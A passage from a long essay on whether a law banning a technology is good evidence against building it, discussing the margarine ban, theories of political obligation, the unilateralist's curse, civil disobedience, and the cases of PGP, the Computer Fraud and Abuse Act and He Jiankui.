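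In 1923 the US Congress banned interstate trade in filled milk (skimmed milk with vegetable oil in place of the cream), calling it harmful to health and a fraud on the public. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1938 and 1944, and it lasted until a lower federal court struck it down in 1972. Miller (1997), in *The True Story of Carolene Products*, calls the 1938 decision an injustice and notes that supermarkets now sell filled milk. The law survived because the judges presumed that Congress had a rational basis for it, which is a very easy test to pass. According to Garnett and Parsons, EU courts have tended to require plausible evidence of a hazard before they accept a precautionary measure. A builder can learn much more from a ban that has survived this stricter test, because a law with no evidence behind it would probably have failed.

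## Reasons to comply with a law that seems mistaken

Canada's ban on margarine was poor evidence that nobody should make margarine. Suppose a Canadian food company in 1935 finds a way to give margarine as much vitamin A as butter, removing the only fair objection to it. The managers read the history of the ban and conclude that it exists to protect dairy farmers. They see no good reason against margarine itself, but they still have to decide whether to break the law.

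If a company's managers think a ban on a technology is mistaken, the risk of punishment is one reason to comply anyway. They may also have a moral reason, since many philosophers have thought that people have a duty to obey even mistaken laws. Even if there is no such duty, breaking the ban could harm employees, customers or rivals. The managers might also be wrong to think the ban is mistaken.

### Arguments for a duty to obey

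The duty to obey the law is a duty to do what the law requires because the law requires it. It is supposed to cover every law of a reasonably just state and bind all its citizens, though stronger reasons can outweigh it. Hurd rejects this duty along with practical authority in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), no account of where the duty comes from is now widely accepted.

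M. B. E. Smith wrote one of the best-known attacks on the duty to obey the law in 1973. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 8*, a set of lecture notes on Smith's article, separates the question of whether this duty exists from whether illegality is evidence that an act is wrong and whether people should fear fines. Someone who thinks a driver has even a slight moral reason to stop at a stop sign in an empty desert, where stopping does nobody any good, probably believes in the duty.

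One argument for a duty to obey the law is that citizens have consented to obey. John Locke held in the seventeenth century that nobody can come under political power without their own consent, but hardly anybody has given it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* notes that Locke counted even travelling on a country's highways as tacit consent, although travellers do not mean to promise anything and have no practical way to avoid the roads. Voting does not show consent either, because if voting and staying at home both count as consent, nobody can refuse. Raz (1985), in *The Obligation to Obey*, accepts that real consent to a fairly just government creates a duty. He consented only once, in an oath during national service, when refusing would have meant a court martial, and he doubts that the oath ever bound him.

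Hart and John Rawls developed the argument from fair play, which rests on what people receive rather than what they promise. If others make sacrifices to keep the rules of a shared scheme, someone who enjoys the benefits but breaks the rules takes unfair advantage of them. A fisherman does this when he ignores a catch limit that everyone else respects.

The usual objection to the fair-play argument is that governments provide most of their benefits whether or not people want them. Smith adds that breaking a law is unfair to nobody if it leaves nobody worse off. That claim goes too far, since a fare dodger on a half-empty train seems to treat the paying passengers unfairly without making them worse off. Dagger still defends the argument in *Authority, Legitimacy, and the Obligation to Obey the Law* (2018), as does Klosko in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice* (2020). Klosko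 complains that rival theories neglect the need to give something back for benefits received. But people owe a fair share only toward something worthwhile, and the margarine ban gave most Canadians nothing in return for their restraint. Fair play supports obeying the ban only if people owe obedience to the legal system as a whole, including its mistaken laws.

Rawls came to think that fair play might bind only people who hold public office. For everyone else he proposed a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us", whether or not they have promised to do so or accepted benefits. The philosopher A. John Simmons asks what "apply to us" could mean. In his example, an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers might benefit philosophers, and do so justly, but that would not entitle it to demand that they pay dues.

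The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron answers that justice requires a state's work but not the institute's. *Obey the Just States?*, a set of Pomona College course notes on Waldron, gives the example of "one person, one vote", a principle that holds among the citizens of a particular country and needs a state to administer it. The encyclopedia replies that justice also does not require much of what good governments do, such as zoning land or choosing national holidays. Justice did not require a margarine ban, so Waldron's answer leaves the managers free to ignore the ban. Smith objects more simply that a duty to support an institution does not require obedience when disobedience would do it no harm.

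The philosopher Thomas Christiano's argument for obeying a law that seems mistaken applies only to democracies. Citizens disagree about what is just, and a democracy treats them as equals by giving each an equal say. Someone who disobeys the resulting law puts their own judgment above everyone else's, which Christiano calls treating "myself like a god or the others like children". Ten, in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, explains that on this view citizens must obey even a law that gets equality wrong. But Christiano, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, derives democracy and liberal rights from the same principle of equality, so a majority that takes away a minority's basic rights undermines its own claim to obedience.

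In *Judgments of Superiority* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2016), Jason Brennan, a critic of democracy, quotes Christiano's remark about gods and children to attack the idea that people must obey the law because of what disobedience expresses. The margarine case supports him. The company's chemist can believe that she knows more about vitamins than Parliament did without thinking she is a god. If she makes margarine in her own kitchen, she expresses nothing to anyone. A citizen can also respect a vote without obeying the resulting law in every case, for example by openly arguing for its repeal.

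Philip Soper argues that people owe the law deference, which is weaker than obedience. According to Green's review of Soper's 2002 book, both titled *The Ethics of Deference*, Soper thinks people should give the law's requirements some weight even when they believe them wrong and never agreed to them. He reasons that anyone who accepts that society needs a government would expect this deference if they were running it, so they should be willing to show it to others. Soper had pointed out in *The Moral Value of Law* that there could be a moral reason to obey every law and that this reason could still be easy to outweigh.

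Green objects to Soper's further claim that a rule which is too unjust is not law, because it would force Soper to say either that the United States had no legal system for most of its history, or that reasonable people could doubt whether slavery and segregation were serious wrongs. Someone could drop that claim and keep the advice about deference, though it does not fit the margarine ban well. A person in charge of a government might expect others to defer to its honest mistakes, but could hardly expect them to defer to a law passed as a favour to the dairy lobby.

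Smith proposes two ways to measure how strong a duty to obey the law could be. The first is to ask how wrong it is to break a law when nothing else is at stake, as at the stop sign in the desert. Most people would say it is hardly wrong at all. The second is to ask how much worse an already wrong act becomes when it is also illegal. Murder seems no worse for being illegal, so Smith concludes that the duty is so weak that people would do best to ignore it. One objection, from the lecture notes, is that tax evasion does seem worse because it is illegal. But tax evasion differs from murder because the law decides how much each person owes, so the example shows only that some laws create moral duties.

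Raz thinks that people have duties to obey particular laws, such as safety rules written by experts who know more than they do.

### Companies, engineers and people without a vote

Each of the four arguments is more convincing for a company than for most citizens. A company that promised to follow a regulator's rules in return for a licence has actually consented. *The Questions of Authority* (Schauer, 1992) makes a similar point about public officials, whose oaths are real promises, while ordinary citizens' consent is mostly metaphorical. The company also accepted the law's benefits voluntarily, since its owners chose to incorporate and use the courts to enforce its contracts. A large company can also do more damage to a just institution, since a regulator that cannot control the biggest firm in an industry will struggle to control the rest. And if the company lobbied against a ban and lost,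 ignoring the ban gives its managers a second say that other voters do not have.

An individual engineer has usually consented to very little, unless she took an oath or signed a code of conduct to enter her profession. Fair play may require something of her, but she would have benefited from the police and roads whatever she did. One engineer's disobedience rarely weakens an institution. Christiano's argument, if sound, applies to her fully because she had the same say as everybody else. How much weight she should give the lawmakers' judgment depends, as Raz argues, on how much she knows.

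Most of these arguments fail for someone living under an undemocratic government. Forced oaths do not count as consent, and the natural duty covers only reasonably just institutions. Christiano's argument does not apply either, because he thinks that only a liberal democracy publicly treats people as equals (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *The Constitution of Equality*). Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, considers the related idea that democracies have fewer "authority gaps" than other states. The fair play argument still applies in part, because even under a dictatorship people may be making sacrifices for something useful. A printer in Tudor England had no duty to submit his books to the censor, but if his neighbours were following a rule against polluting the well, he should have followed it too.

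Some people in democracies are in a similar position. In 1935 Canada denied most First Nations people the vote in federal elections, so Christiano's argument gives no reason why they should have obeyed the ban on margarine.

### Whether legal obligations are moral obligations

The managers have assumed that margarine is illegal whether or not they have any moral reason to comply. The legal philosophers Mark Greenberg and Scott Hershovitz question this assumption. As *How To Think About Law as Morality* (Schaus, 2015) explains, they start from the fact that legislatures and courts change people's circumstances and thereby change what people morally ought to do. They propose that legal obligations are some of the moral obligations that arise in this way. For example, people had a moral duty not to drive drunk before any statute, but it was vague. When a legislature studies the question and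 sets an alcohol limit, the duty becomes more precise, and on this view the more precise duty is the legal one.

Greenberg adds that an obligation is legal only if a person ought to fulfil it, all things considered, and only if it arose in "the legally proper way". The second condition excludes, for example, a duty to protest against a wicked statute, even though the legislature gave rise to that duty by passing the statute.

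If Greenberg is right, breaking a legal obligation is always wrong, so something close to the entailment claim is true by definition. But then, if the managers had no moral obligation to give up margarine, they would have no legal obligation either, whatever Parliament enacted. They would have to answer the moral question before they could know whether making margarine was illegal, so its illegality could not be evidence about that question. The inference works only if "illegal" has its ordinary sense, in which a builder can look up whether something is illegal.

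Schaus objects that Greenberg's view does not fit how people think about law. In his example, a football coach delayed by terrible traffic arrives minutes before the match and finds that the only free space has a "No parking" sign. It may be best to park there and accept the ticket. Most people would say that the coach rightly broke a legal obligation, but Greenberg has to say either that there was no such obligation or that the coach should not have parked. Greenberg could instead count moral obligations that other reasons can outweigh. The managers would then still have to ask whether a mistaken ban creates any moral obligation at all.

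Watson's *In What Sense Is Law a Moral Practice?* distinguishes two claims he finds in Hershovitz's work. The modest claim, which nobody denies, is that laws often change what people owe each other. The stronger claim is that all legal duties are moral duties. As Watson reconstructs the argument, Hershovitz supports the stronger claim by saying that the law that matters to legal philosophers consists of rules that courts can enforce and that people really ought to follow.

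Watson rejects this argument with the example of a lawyer who is late for court and reaches a stop sign on an open plain with no other car in sight. She might think that the law requires her to stop but still wonder whether she should. If the stronger claim is right, her question is confused, because working out what the law demands would already settle what she ought to do. Defenders of the claim can reply that people identify the law by rules of thumb that sometimes fail, or that the lawyer has a legal duty that her hurry outweighs. The first reply fits this case poorly, because she is looking straight at the sign. Her question makes sense, and so does the managers' question about margarine.

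The modest claim is still useful to a builder, because a mistaken ban can change what people owe each other too.

### How a ban changes the effects of building

Flanigan (2020), in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, suggests asking whether people have reasons to obey the law before asking whether they have an obligation to. A ban triggers some of these reasons, much as a higher price of milk triggers a reason to buy less in Enoch's example.

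People rely on rules when they decide what to be careful about. A Canadian shopper in 1935 could assume that a yellow spread was butter, because nothing else was legal. A company selling margarine there could therefore deceive its customers far more easily than one in Britain could. A clear label would prevent this but also alert the police. The problem is more serious with lasers. If airlines trust a ban on strong lasers, they may not buy protective glasses for their pilots. Selling such a laser could then be more dangerous than if there were no ban, even if lawmakers were wrong to pass it.

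Raz gives an example in which a ban makes a harmless act harmful. So many people have barbecues in a beauty spot that one more makes no difference. The government then bans them, and because the ban might reverse the damage, each person now has a reason to stop. Raz says such reasons depend on what people do. If everyone has forgotten a rule ten years later, there is no point in following it, except to avoid a penalty or a misunderstanding.

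Breaking the law also puts other people at legal risk. The managers may be willing to risk prison for making margarine, but their chemist and delivery drivers could be prosecuted as well. The managers should at least warn them, though a driver who badly needs the job may not feel free to refuse the work. Customers lose protection too. No inspector will have visited the factory, courts generally refuse to enforce contracts for illegal goods, and someone who falls ill from a bad batch may be afraid to report it.

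Rivals who obey the ban lose business to a company that breaks it. If enough companies break it, the others have to join them or close. How much this counts against the company depends on how it gained its advantage. A firm that undercuts its rivals by skipping safety tests saves money by putting its customers at risk. Margarine, by contrast, was cheap because its ingredients were, and customers shared the savings. The dairy farmers would also have lost sales, but they had no right to protection from an honest competitor.

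Open defiance of a law can encourage others to break the law. Raz gives the example of protesters who block the roads to a nuclear power station. Their protest could lead other people to use force whenever they dislike a policy, which would weaken a government that he thinks is reasonably just. Similarly, a company that defied the margarine ban and got away with it might embolden dairies that watered their milk. Raz notes that undiscovered lawbreaking does not have this effect. But a company that keeps its defiance secret cannot label its product honestly or invite inspectors in.

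These reasons apply only while the ban is in force. They count against making margarine in Canada in 1935, but not against making it in Britain or campaigning for repeal.

### The unilateralist's curse

The managers might also be wrong about the ban. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when many people can each take an action alone, the action will be taken too often, even if they all want what is best for everyone.

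Suppose ten teams could each build a device that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is worthwhile. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one team builds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 30 teams, it is about 96%. This can happen even if no team is careless or greedy, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic team.

Bostrom and colleagues' model is slightly more general. Each agent's estimate of a project's value is the true value *V* plus a random error. If *N* agents judge a project whose true value is negative, the probability that at least one of them thinks it positive is

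1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an agent's error is less than *x*. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent approves the project about 16% of the time. With four agents the chance that someone approves it is about 50%, and with ten it is about 82%.

The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. It is also the reverse of Condorcet's theorem, because the larger a group is, the further its highest estimate tends to be above the truth. In 1859 many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few would do little harm, did so, and rabbits became a major pest there.

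The same problem arises in reverse when any member of a group can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. Similarly, a mistaken ban can last for decades if several bodies must all agree to repeal it.

They describe three ways to lift the curse. In the first, the people who could act share their information and reasoning before anyone decides. This may settle the disagreement, but they may not know who the others are, and sometimes releasing the information is what they are afraid of.

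In the second, each person decides alone but corrects for the curse. They ask what the project is probably worth if they are the most optimistic person in the group, much as a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, they should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and if four can, only if it is above 1. Few people could do this calculation for a real project.

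The third way is to defer to the group in action while keeping one's own opinion. Almost any rule that gives the decision to the group or to one person would work, even one that let the tallest member decide. Better rules are to follow existing laws and customs, take a majority vote, or imagine a vote when a real one is impossible. If the ten teams voted and built the device only if at least six approved, the chance of building it would fall from 65% to about one in 7,000. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975.

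### Institutions and mavericks

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions already deal with the curse in most areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such problems. Markets similarly depend on innovators who try things that most people think will fail. He thinks the curse matters most for risks of rare disasters, poorly regulated activities such as adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and new technologies.

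If Armstrong is right, people who work in well-regulated fields need not worry much about the curse as long as they follow the rules. The malaria researcher can be optimistic because somebody else will test the drug. A company that sells the drug illegally, without those tests, does not have this excuse.

A more hostile response is that unilateral action has mostly been good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists many people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. The essay adds that plenty of forces already discourage independent action, including loyalty to friends and punishment of dissenters, so a further rule in favour of conformity would slow progress.

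Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might not have done more good than harm. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to it presumably thought he should not. They reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that an imagined vote could include more people than those able to act.

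The second reply deals well with Tubman and Schindler. The people their actions affected most would have voted overwhelmingly for those actions, and had no say in the laws that the two broke. The reply works less well for scientific mavericks, whose contemporaries often did disagree with them. But a scientist who publishes an unpopular theory usually does little damage if it is wrong, and other scientists can refute it. The same is not true of building a dangerous device. One commenter on the essay suggests that people should "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which allows the maverick theory without permitting the device.

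### Whether a law can decide for the group

A law can prevent the unilateralist's curse only if builders follow it even when they disagree with it. If each of the ten teams obeys a ban only when it already thinks the device is harmful, the chance that at least one of them builds it is still 65%.

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 devices are bad, and lawmakers ban 18 bad ones and 7 acceptable ones. Suppose that ten teams could build each device, that each team judges 90% of devices correctly, and that everyone's mistakes are independent. On average, one team in ten will disagree with a correct ban, and nine in ten will disagree with a mistaken one. Across the 25 banned devices there will be about 81 disagreements, and the team will be right in about 63 of them, or 78%.

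If every team that disagrees with a ban goes ahead, they will together build all 7 acceptable devices and about 12 of the 18 bad ones. Most of the banned devices they build will therefore be bad, even though each team that disagrees is probably right. This is because the nine teams that notice a mistaken ban add only one kind of device between them, while a single team that wrongly rejects a correct ban is enough to do the harm.

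Under these assumptions, deferring to the law prevents 12 bad devices but also 7 acceptable ones. This is worthwhile if the bad devices do about as much harm as the acceptable ones do good, but not if the acceptable ones are much more valuable. A team can do better by finding out what other competent teams think. If it is the only one of the ten that disagrees with the ban, it is almost certainly mistaken, while if nine disagree, the lawmakers almost certainly are. The team has to ask, because teams that obey the ban may privately think it mistaken.

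A national law does not bind teams in other countries. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if everyone defers to national laws, the curse reappears among governments, and the country with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. Ten governments that each have a 10% chance of wrongly allowing a harmful device are in the same position as the ten teams. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much closer to a decision by the whole group, because almost every state has joined it.

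Bostrom and colleagues also admit that deferring to existing institutions can mean deferring to biased ones, as it did with the margarine ban. The managers were not alone in their favorable view of margarine, which millions of people in Britain and the United States had eaten for decades. Any harm would have fallen mainly on the people who chose to eat it, and the government could have taken it off the shelves. The unilateralist's curse therefore gave the managers little reason to obey the ban, but the danger to their staff and the risk of misleading shoppers were still reasons to do so.

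Suppose one team thinks a ban on releasing gene-drive mosquitoes is mistaken. A gene drive is a genetic alteration that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population and might stop the mosquitoes from carrying malaria. The team might be right about the benefits. But people in the surrounding region could not opt out of the release, and nobody could be sure that it could be reversed. However good its own reasons seem, the team should comply unless most of the other scientists able to release the mosquitoes also think the ban is mistaken.

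## Civil disobedience and other justified lawbreaking

On 1 December 1955 Rosa Parks, a Black passenger on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, refused to give up her seat once the whites-only rows had filled. City law required her to move, and the police arrested her, but hardly anyone now thinks she should have obeyed. Her refusal helped start a year-long boycott of the buses, and in 1956 the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated buses.

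People who doubt that a law against a technology is good evidence against building it often cite cases like hers. If it was right to break the laws on slavery and segregation, perhaps an engineer may also ignore a ban on a device. Whether that follows depends on what justified breaking those laws.

### Rawls's definition

John Rawls, who proposed the natural duty to comply with just institutions, also wrote the standard account of when people may break the law anyway. He defines civil disobedience in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience* as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that is also a political act, usually aimed at changing a law or policy. The protesters must appeal to principles of justice that the whole society shares, not just to private religious belief or self-interest. They also accept the legal consequences, because it is hard to convince others that they are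 sincere and accepting punishment helps.

Protesters may break a law they do not object to. Rawls points out that someone who opposes a harsh treason law should not commit treason to protest it, and might trespass instead.

Rawls thought civil disobedience in a nearly just democracy should normally meet three conditions. The injustice should be serious and clear, such as denying a minority the vote. The protesters should already have tried ordinary politics in good faith and failed. If many groups have equally good claims, they should coordinate, since too much lawbreaking at once could damage a constitution they all have a duty to support.

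These conditions would rule out most protests by manufacturers. Rawls thinks economic policies are usually poor targets, because reasonable people disagree about them and it is hard to check the influence of self-interest. The Canadian managers who wanted to make margarine stood to profit, and the ban took away nobody's basic liberties, so Rawls would have told them to campaign for repeal.

### Brownlee and Delmas

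Brownlee's *Expert Report* (2023), written for a Canadian court in the case of two climate activists, defines civil disobedience more loosely, as a conscientious breach of law that communicates something and aims to bring about change by persuasion rather than coercion. She does not require advance notice, because the police would often stop the protest before it began. She does not require nonviolence either, since a nonviolent act such as an ambulance strike can do more harm than breaking a window. Nor does she require fidelity to the legal system, because that would oddly exclude Gandhi, who wanted to end British rule in India. She still thinks nonviolence helps to make a protest defensible, as does fidelity to law in a working democracy.

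Brownlee considers civil disobedience justified when it responds to an urgent moral need, when legal alternatives are futile, and when the protesters do no more than they have to. She suggests testing whether a need is urgent by asking "What for?" Someone who needs water to survive has a different sort of need from someone who needs it to wash the dishes. Engineers can ask the same question. A team that needs to build a banned water filter for a town with cholera has a much better answer than one that needs a jammer to keep a theatre quiet.

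Delmas (2018) argues in *A Duty to Resist* that few real protests have met the standard definition of civil disobedience, and that even Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's did not. She argues that covert, evasive or destructive lawbreaking can be justified too. She also argues that the usual grounds for a duty to obey the law, such as fairness and the natural duty of justice, support a duty to disobey when the law is unjust. For example, if people owe help to strangers in danger, some people in 1850 may have been obliged to hide fugitives from slavery, which they could only do in secret.

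Delmas is right that secrecy and evasion can be justified, but accounts looser than Rawls's partly give up a safeguard. When a protester acts in public and accepts arrest, as Rawls requires, other people can see what she did, judge her reasons and stop her if she is wrong. People may need that protection from a laboratory secretly building a banned technology, though few needed it from a family hiding a fugitive.

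### Refusal, necessity, evasion and test cases

Other kinds of principled lawbreaking resemble civil disobedience. In conscientious refusal, a person declines to do something the law orders, without necessarily hoping to change anybody's mind, as when a pacifist refuses to join the army. Because refusal is usually a response to an order, it more often leads engineers not to build something than to build it. If a government ordered firms to put a hidden entrance for the police in their software, for example, an engineer could refuse to write it. Rawls calls secret disobedience of this kind conscientious evasion, and his example is breaking a fugitive slave law.

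Breaking the law can also be acceptable when an emergency makes it necessary. Bowles, in *The law isn't enough*, gives the example of a man who steals bread to feed his starving family. The man doesn't object to the law against theft and isn't trying to send a message by breaking it. An engineer would be in the same position if she switched on a home-made jammer to stop somebody from setting off a bomb by phone. Brownlee describes two explanations of why such acts are acceptable. The first is that the person commits a small injustice to prevent a larger one. The second is that the emergency overwhelms the person's will. Brownlee thinks the second explanation misdescribes people like Parks, who made a considered choice.

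Finally, someone may break a law so that a court can rule on whether it is valid. Rawls distinguishes this from civil disobedience because people who bring a test case are prepared to stop if they lose. In the United States, at least, people can sometimes test a law's constitutionality in court without breaking it, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, by Delmas and Brownlee, holds that nobody can. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a Berkeley PhD student sued the government in 1995, arguing that its rules treating encryption as a weapon violated his right to free speech. He did not have to export his code without a licence first. Engineers who believe a ban is invalid should find out whether they can sue without breaking it first, since a lawsuit puts nobody at risk from the device while the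 court decides.

### Outweighed evidence and undercut evidence

Good evidence can be misleading. Suppose a smoke alarm goes off, and a cook checks every room and finds no fire. Her search outweighs the alarm, but she should still take it seriously the next time. If she learns instead that a failing battery makes the alarm sound at random, the noise was never a sign of fire. The philosopher John Pollock called this kind of discovery an undercutting defeater, because it shows that the evidence does not support the claim.

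Breaking a law can be justified because other reasons outweigh the evidence the law provides, or because the law provides no such evidence. Someone who speeds while driving a badly injured friend to hospital may be right to break the limit. The limit is still good evidence that driving so fast is dangerous, but the friend's injury outweighs the danger. Montgomery's bus segregation ordinance, by contrast, was no evidence that Rosa Parks ought to give up her seat. The officials behind it wanted to keep Black people subordinate, and Alabama prevented most of its Black citizens from voting. Anyone who knew this had reason not to treat the ordinance as a guide to right and wrong.

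The difference matters to the engineers with the laser. A ban with a likelihood ratio of six raised their estimate that the laser should not be built from 30% to 72%. If a careful trial then gives a good result that is ten times as likely for an acceptable laser as for a bad one, the estimate falls to about 20%. If they learn instead that a minister's cousin, who makes a rival product, wrote the ban, the ratio drops to about one and the estimate returns to 30%. It does not fall below 30%, because a corrupt ban is no evidence that a device is good, although people who expose the bad motives behind a law often argue as if it were.

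Parks's case and others like it therefore show only that some illegal acts are not wrong, as the Fugitive Slave Act had already shown. They are a poor guide to bans in general, because people remember them for the protesters being right and forget the many safety rules that no one thought of defying.

Sometimes even the law was divided. Delmas describes the Freedom Riders, Black and white activists who rode buses together through the American South in 1961. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1946 against segregation in interstate travel, but southern authorities ignored the ruling, and police in Mississippi arrested the riders for breaching the peace. Someone consulting the law to learn whether the riders were doing wrong would have found two answers and had to ask which lawmakers were more likely to be right.

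Brownlee borrows a test from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who suggests three signs that future generations will condemn a practice: the arguments against it are already well known, its supporters appeal to tradition or human nature instead of answering those arguments, and they avoid facts that would make them uncomfortable. Segregation showed all three signs, but the ban on phone jammers does not, since the FCC answers objections to it by explaining what jammers do to emergency calls.

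### Whether building something can be civil disobedience

Most famous protests involved sitting, marching or refusing to comply, but some involved making or providing something illegal. In 1930 Gandhi walked 240 miles to the sea with thousands of followers and collected salt, which broke the Salt Act of 1882. Millions of Indians followed his example. In Canada, the doctor Henry Morgentaler openly provided illegal abortions in the 1970s and 1980s and called this civil disobedience. Three Montreal juries acquitted him, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a further acquittal and decriminalised abortion.

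So the margarine managers could have protested by making one tub on the steps of Parliament, labelling it, offering some to the members and waiting for the police. This would have misled no shoppers and would not have involved the chemist or the delivery drivers. Rawls would probably still have objected to the target, but the protest would have been civil disobedience by Brownlee's definition.

It would also have ended when the police took the tub away. Many technologies are harder to take back. A sit-in stops when the protesters go home, but released software and organisms keep spreading. The more a product achieves without persuading anyone, the more its release resembles deciding for the public rather than appealing to them. Three cases from the last few decades illustrate this.

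### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and Arthur reported in the *Independent* that exporting it without a licence carried up to 51 months in prison. Americans could legally write such software and give it to each other, but Zimmermann feared that this would change. He explains in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that a Senate bill contained a non-binding resolution which, if it had become law, would have made manufacturers insert "trap doors" for the government. He released PGP before the measure was defeated. He told Salon (1996) that he had hoped to sell it but gave it away so that it would spread while it was still legal.

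It is not clear that Zimmermann broke the export law. He gave PGP to friends, somebody posted it online, and it quickly travelled abroad. In *Dubois' correspondence*, Zimmermann's lawyer said that people had taken steps to keep the program inside the country, and that no law settled whether posting it online counted as export. The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years, and its officers once questioned him at an airport without his lawyer. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996. According to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, one of them stressed that the law had not changed. In a separate patent dispute, Zimmermann had asked the company that controlled the patents on the underlying mathematics for a free licence, and released PGP after it refused.

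The release was only partly public. Zimmermann put his name on the program and argued for it openly, and his lawyer called it "a political statement". But IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) records that he always maintained he had not put it on the internet himself. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) admits that he wanted PGP to spread worldwide but could not say so during the investigation, because it would have helped prove intent. Rawls's protesters break the law and accept the punishment, whereas Zimmermann denied breaking it and reasonably tried to stay out of prison. He also did more than appeal to the majority, telling the Internet Hall of Fame that "we had to change the facts on the ground".

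Zimmermann bore most of the legal risk, but other risks fell on people who had no say, such as anyone harmed by criminals whose messages the police could no longer read. Nobody could have recalled PGP if he had been wrong, so the unilateralist's curse applied to its release. In his defence, cryptographers had published the mathematics in the 1970s, so someone else would probably have released a similar program soon. Human rights groups used PGP to protect witnesses in Guatemala and the Balkans. Most of the evidence for these benefits comes from Zimmermann and his users, and nobody can count the crimes that PGP helped to hide, but protecting witnesses from armies is a very large benefit.

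The export rules also began to look arbitrary. In 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read. It had asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt, and received no answer. Officials had allowed the export of another book of encryption code, but when the engineer Phil Karn asked to export essentially the same code on a floppy disk, they classified the disk as a defence article, even though a foreign spy could have typed in the code from the book.

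In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) made it much easier for American firms to sell strong encryption abroad. The text, posted by the digital rights group EFF (2000), also let programmers export published code without a review if they charged no licence fee. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, trace the change to a long struggle between the computer industry and the government. The industry wanted foreign customers, so the reform alone is weak evidence that Zimmermann was right. The old law was also weak evidence against PGP, because it restricted exports so that American intelligence agencies could read foreign messages, which is a poor reason for Americans not to build a program that protects their own.

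### Security researchers and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main American law against hacking. Albert and Grimmelmann (2023) explain in *Do the Right Thing*, a column for computing professionals, that the law covered only especially important computers when Congress passed it in 1984. Congress then widened it until it could be a crime to "access" almost any internet-connected device without "authorization". Some lawyers argued that a website's terms of service determined what was authorised, in which case lying about one's age on a dating site could be a federal crime.

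This threatened security researchers, who often send data to a stranger's computer to see how it responds, or collect information from websites whose terms forbid automated collection. Many received legal threats, and some faced lawsuits. Their responses covered most of the kinds of lawbreaking that philosophers distinguish. Some presented their findings openly and dared companies to sue, which comes close to civil disobedience. Others delayed announcing their findings until they were unlikely to be caught, which is evasion. Many simply ignored the law. Computer scientists and discrimination researchers went to court, arguing that the Act violated their right to free speech.

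The researchers took most of the legal risk themselves, but a careless test can crash somebody's equipment, and criminals can exploit a flaw announced before the owner has repaired it. Many researchers therefore tell the owner first and publish later, which makes their disobedience much easier to defend because it limits the harm to others if they have misjudged.

The courts eventually agreed with much of what the researchers had said. In 2020 a federal judge held, in the free speech case, that violating terms of service was not a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act further in 2021, when it overturned the conviction of a police officer who had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. It reasoned that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of ordinary people. What the officer did was wrong, but it was not a crime under the Act. In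 May 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith, though companies can still sue over it.

Security researchers could tell without a court ruling that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was poor evidence against their work. Congress wanted to stop people from breaking into computers to steal or cause damage, and finding security flaws so that owners can fix them serves the same purpose. The reason for the ban therefore did not apply to the researchers, although its wording may have covered what they did.

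### He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Their father had HIV, and the scientist had tried to make the girls resistant by disabling the gene CCR5, which most strains of the virus need to infect a cell. A third gene-edited child was born the next year.

Chinese rules from 2003 forbade clinics to alter the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy, but breaking these rules was not in itself a crime. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted the scientist He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. The court also convicted two of his colleagues. It found that the team had forged ethical approval documents and that doctors had implanted the embryos without knowing they were edited.

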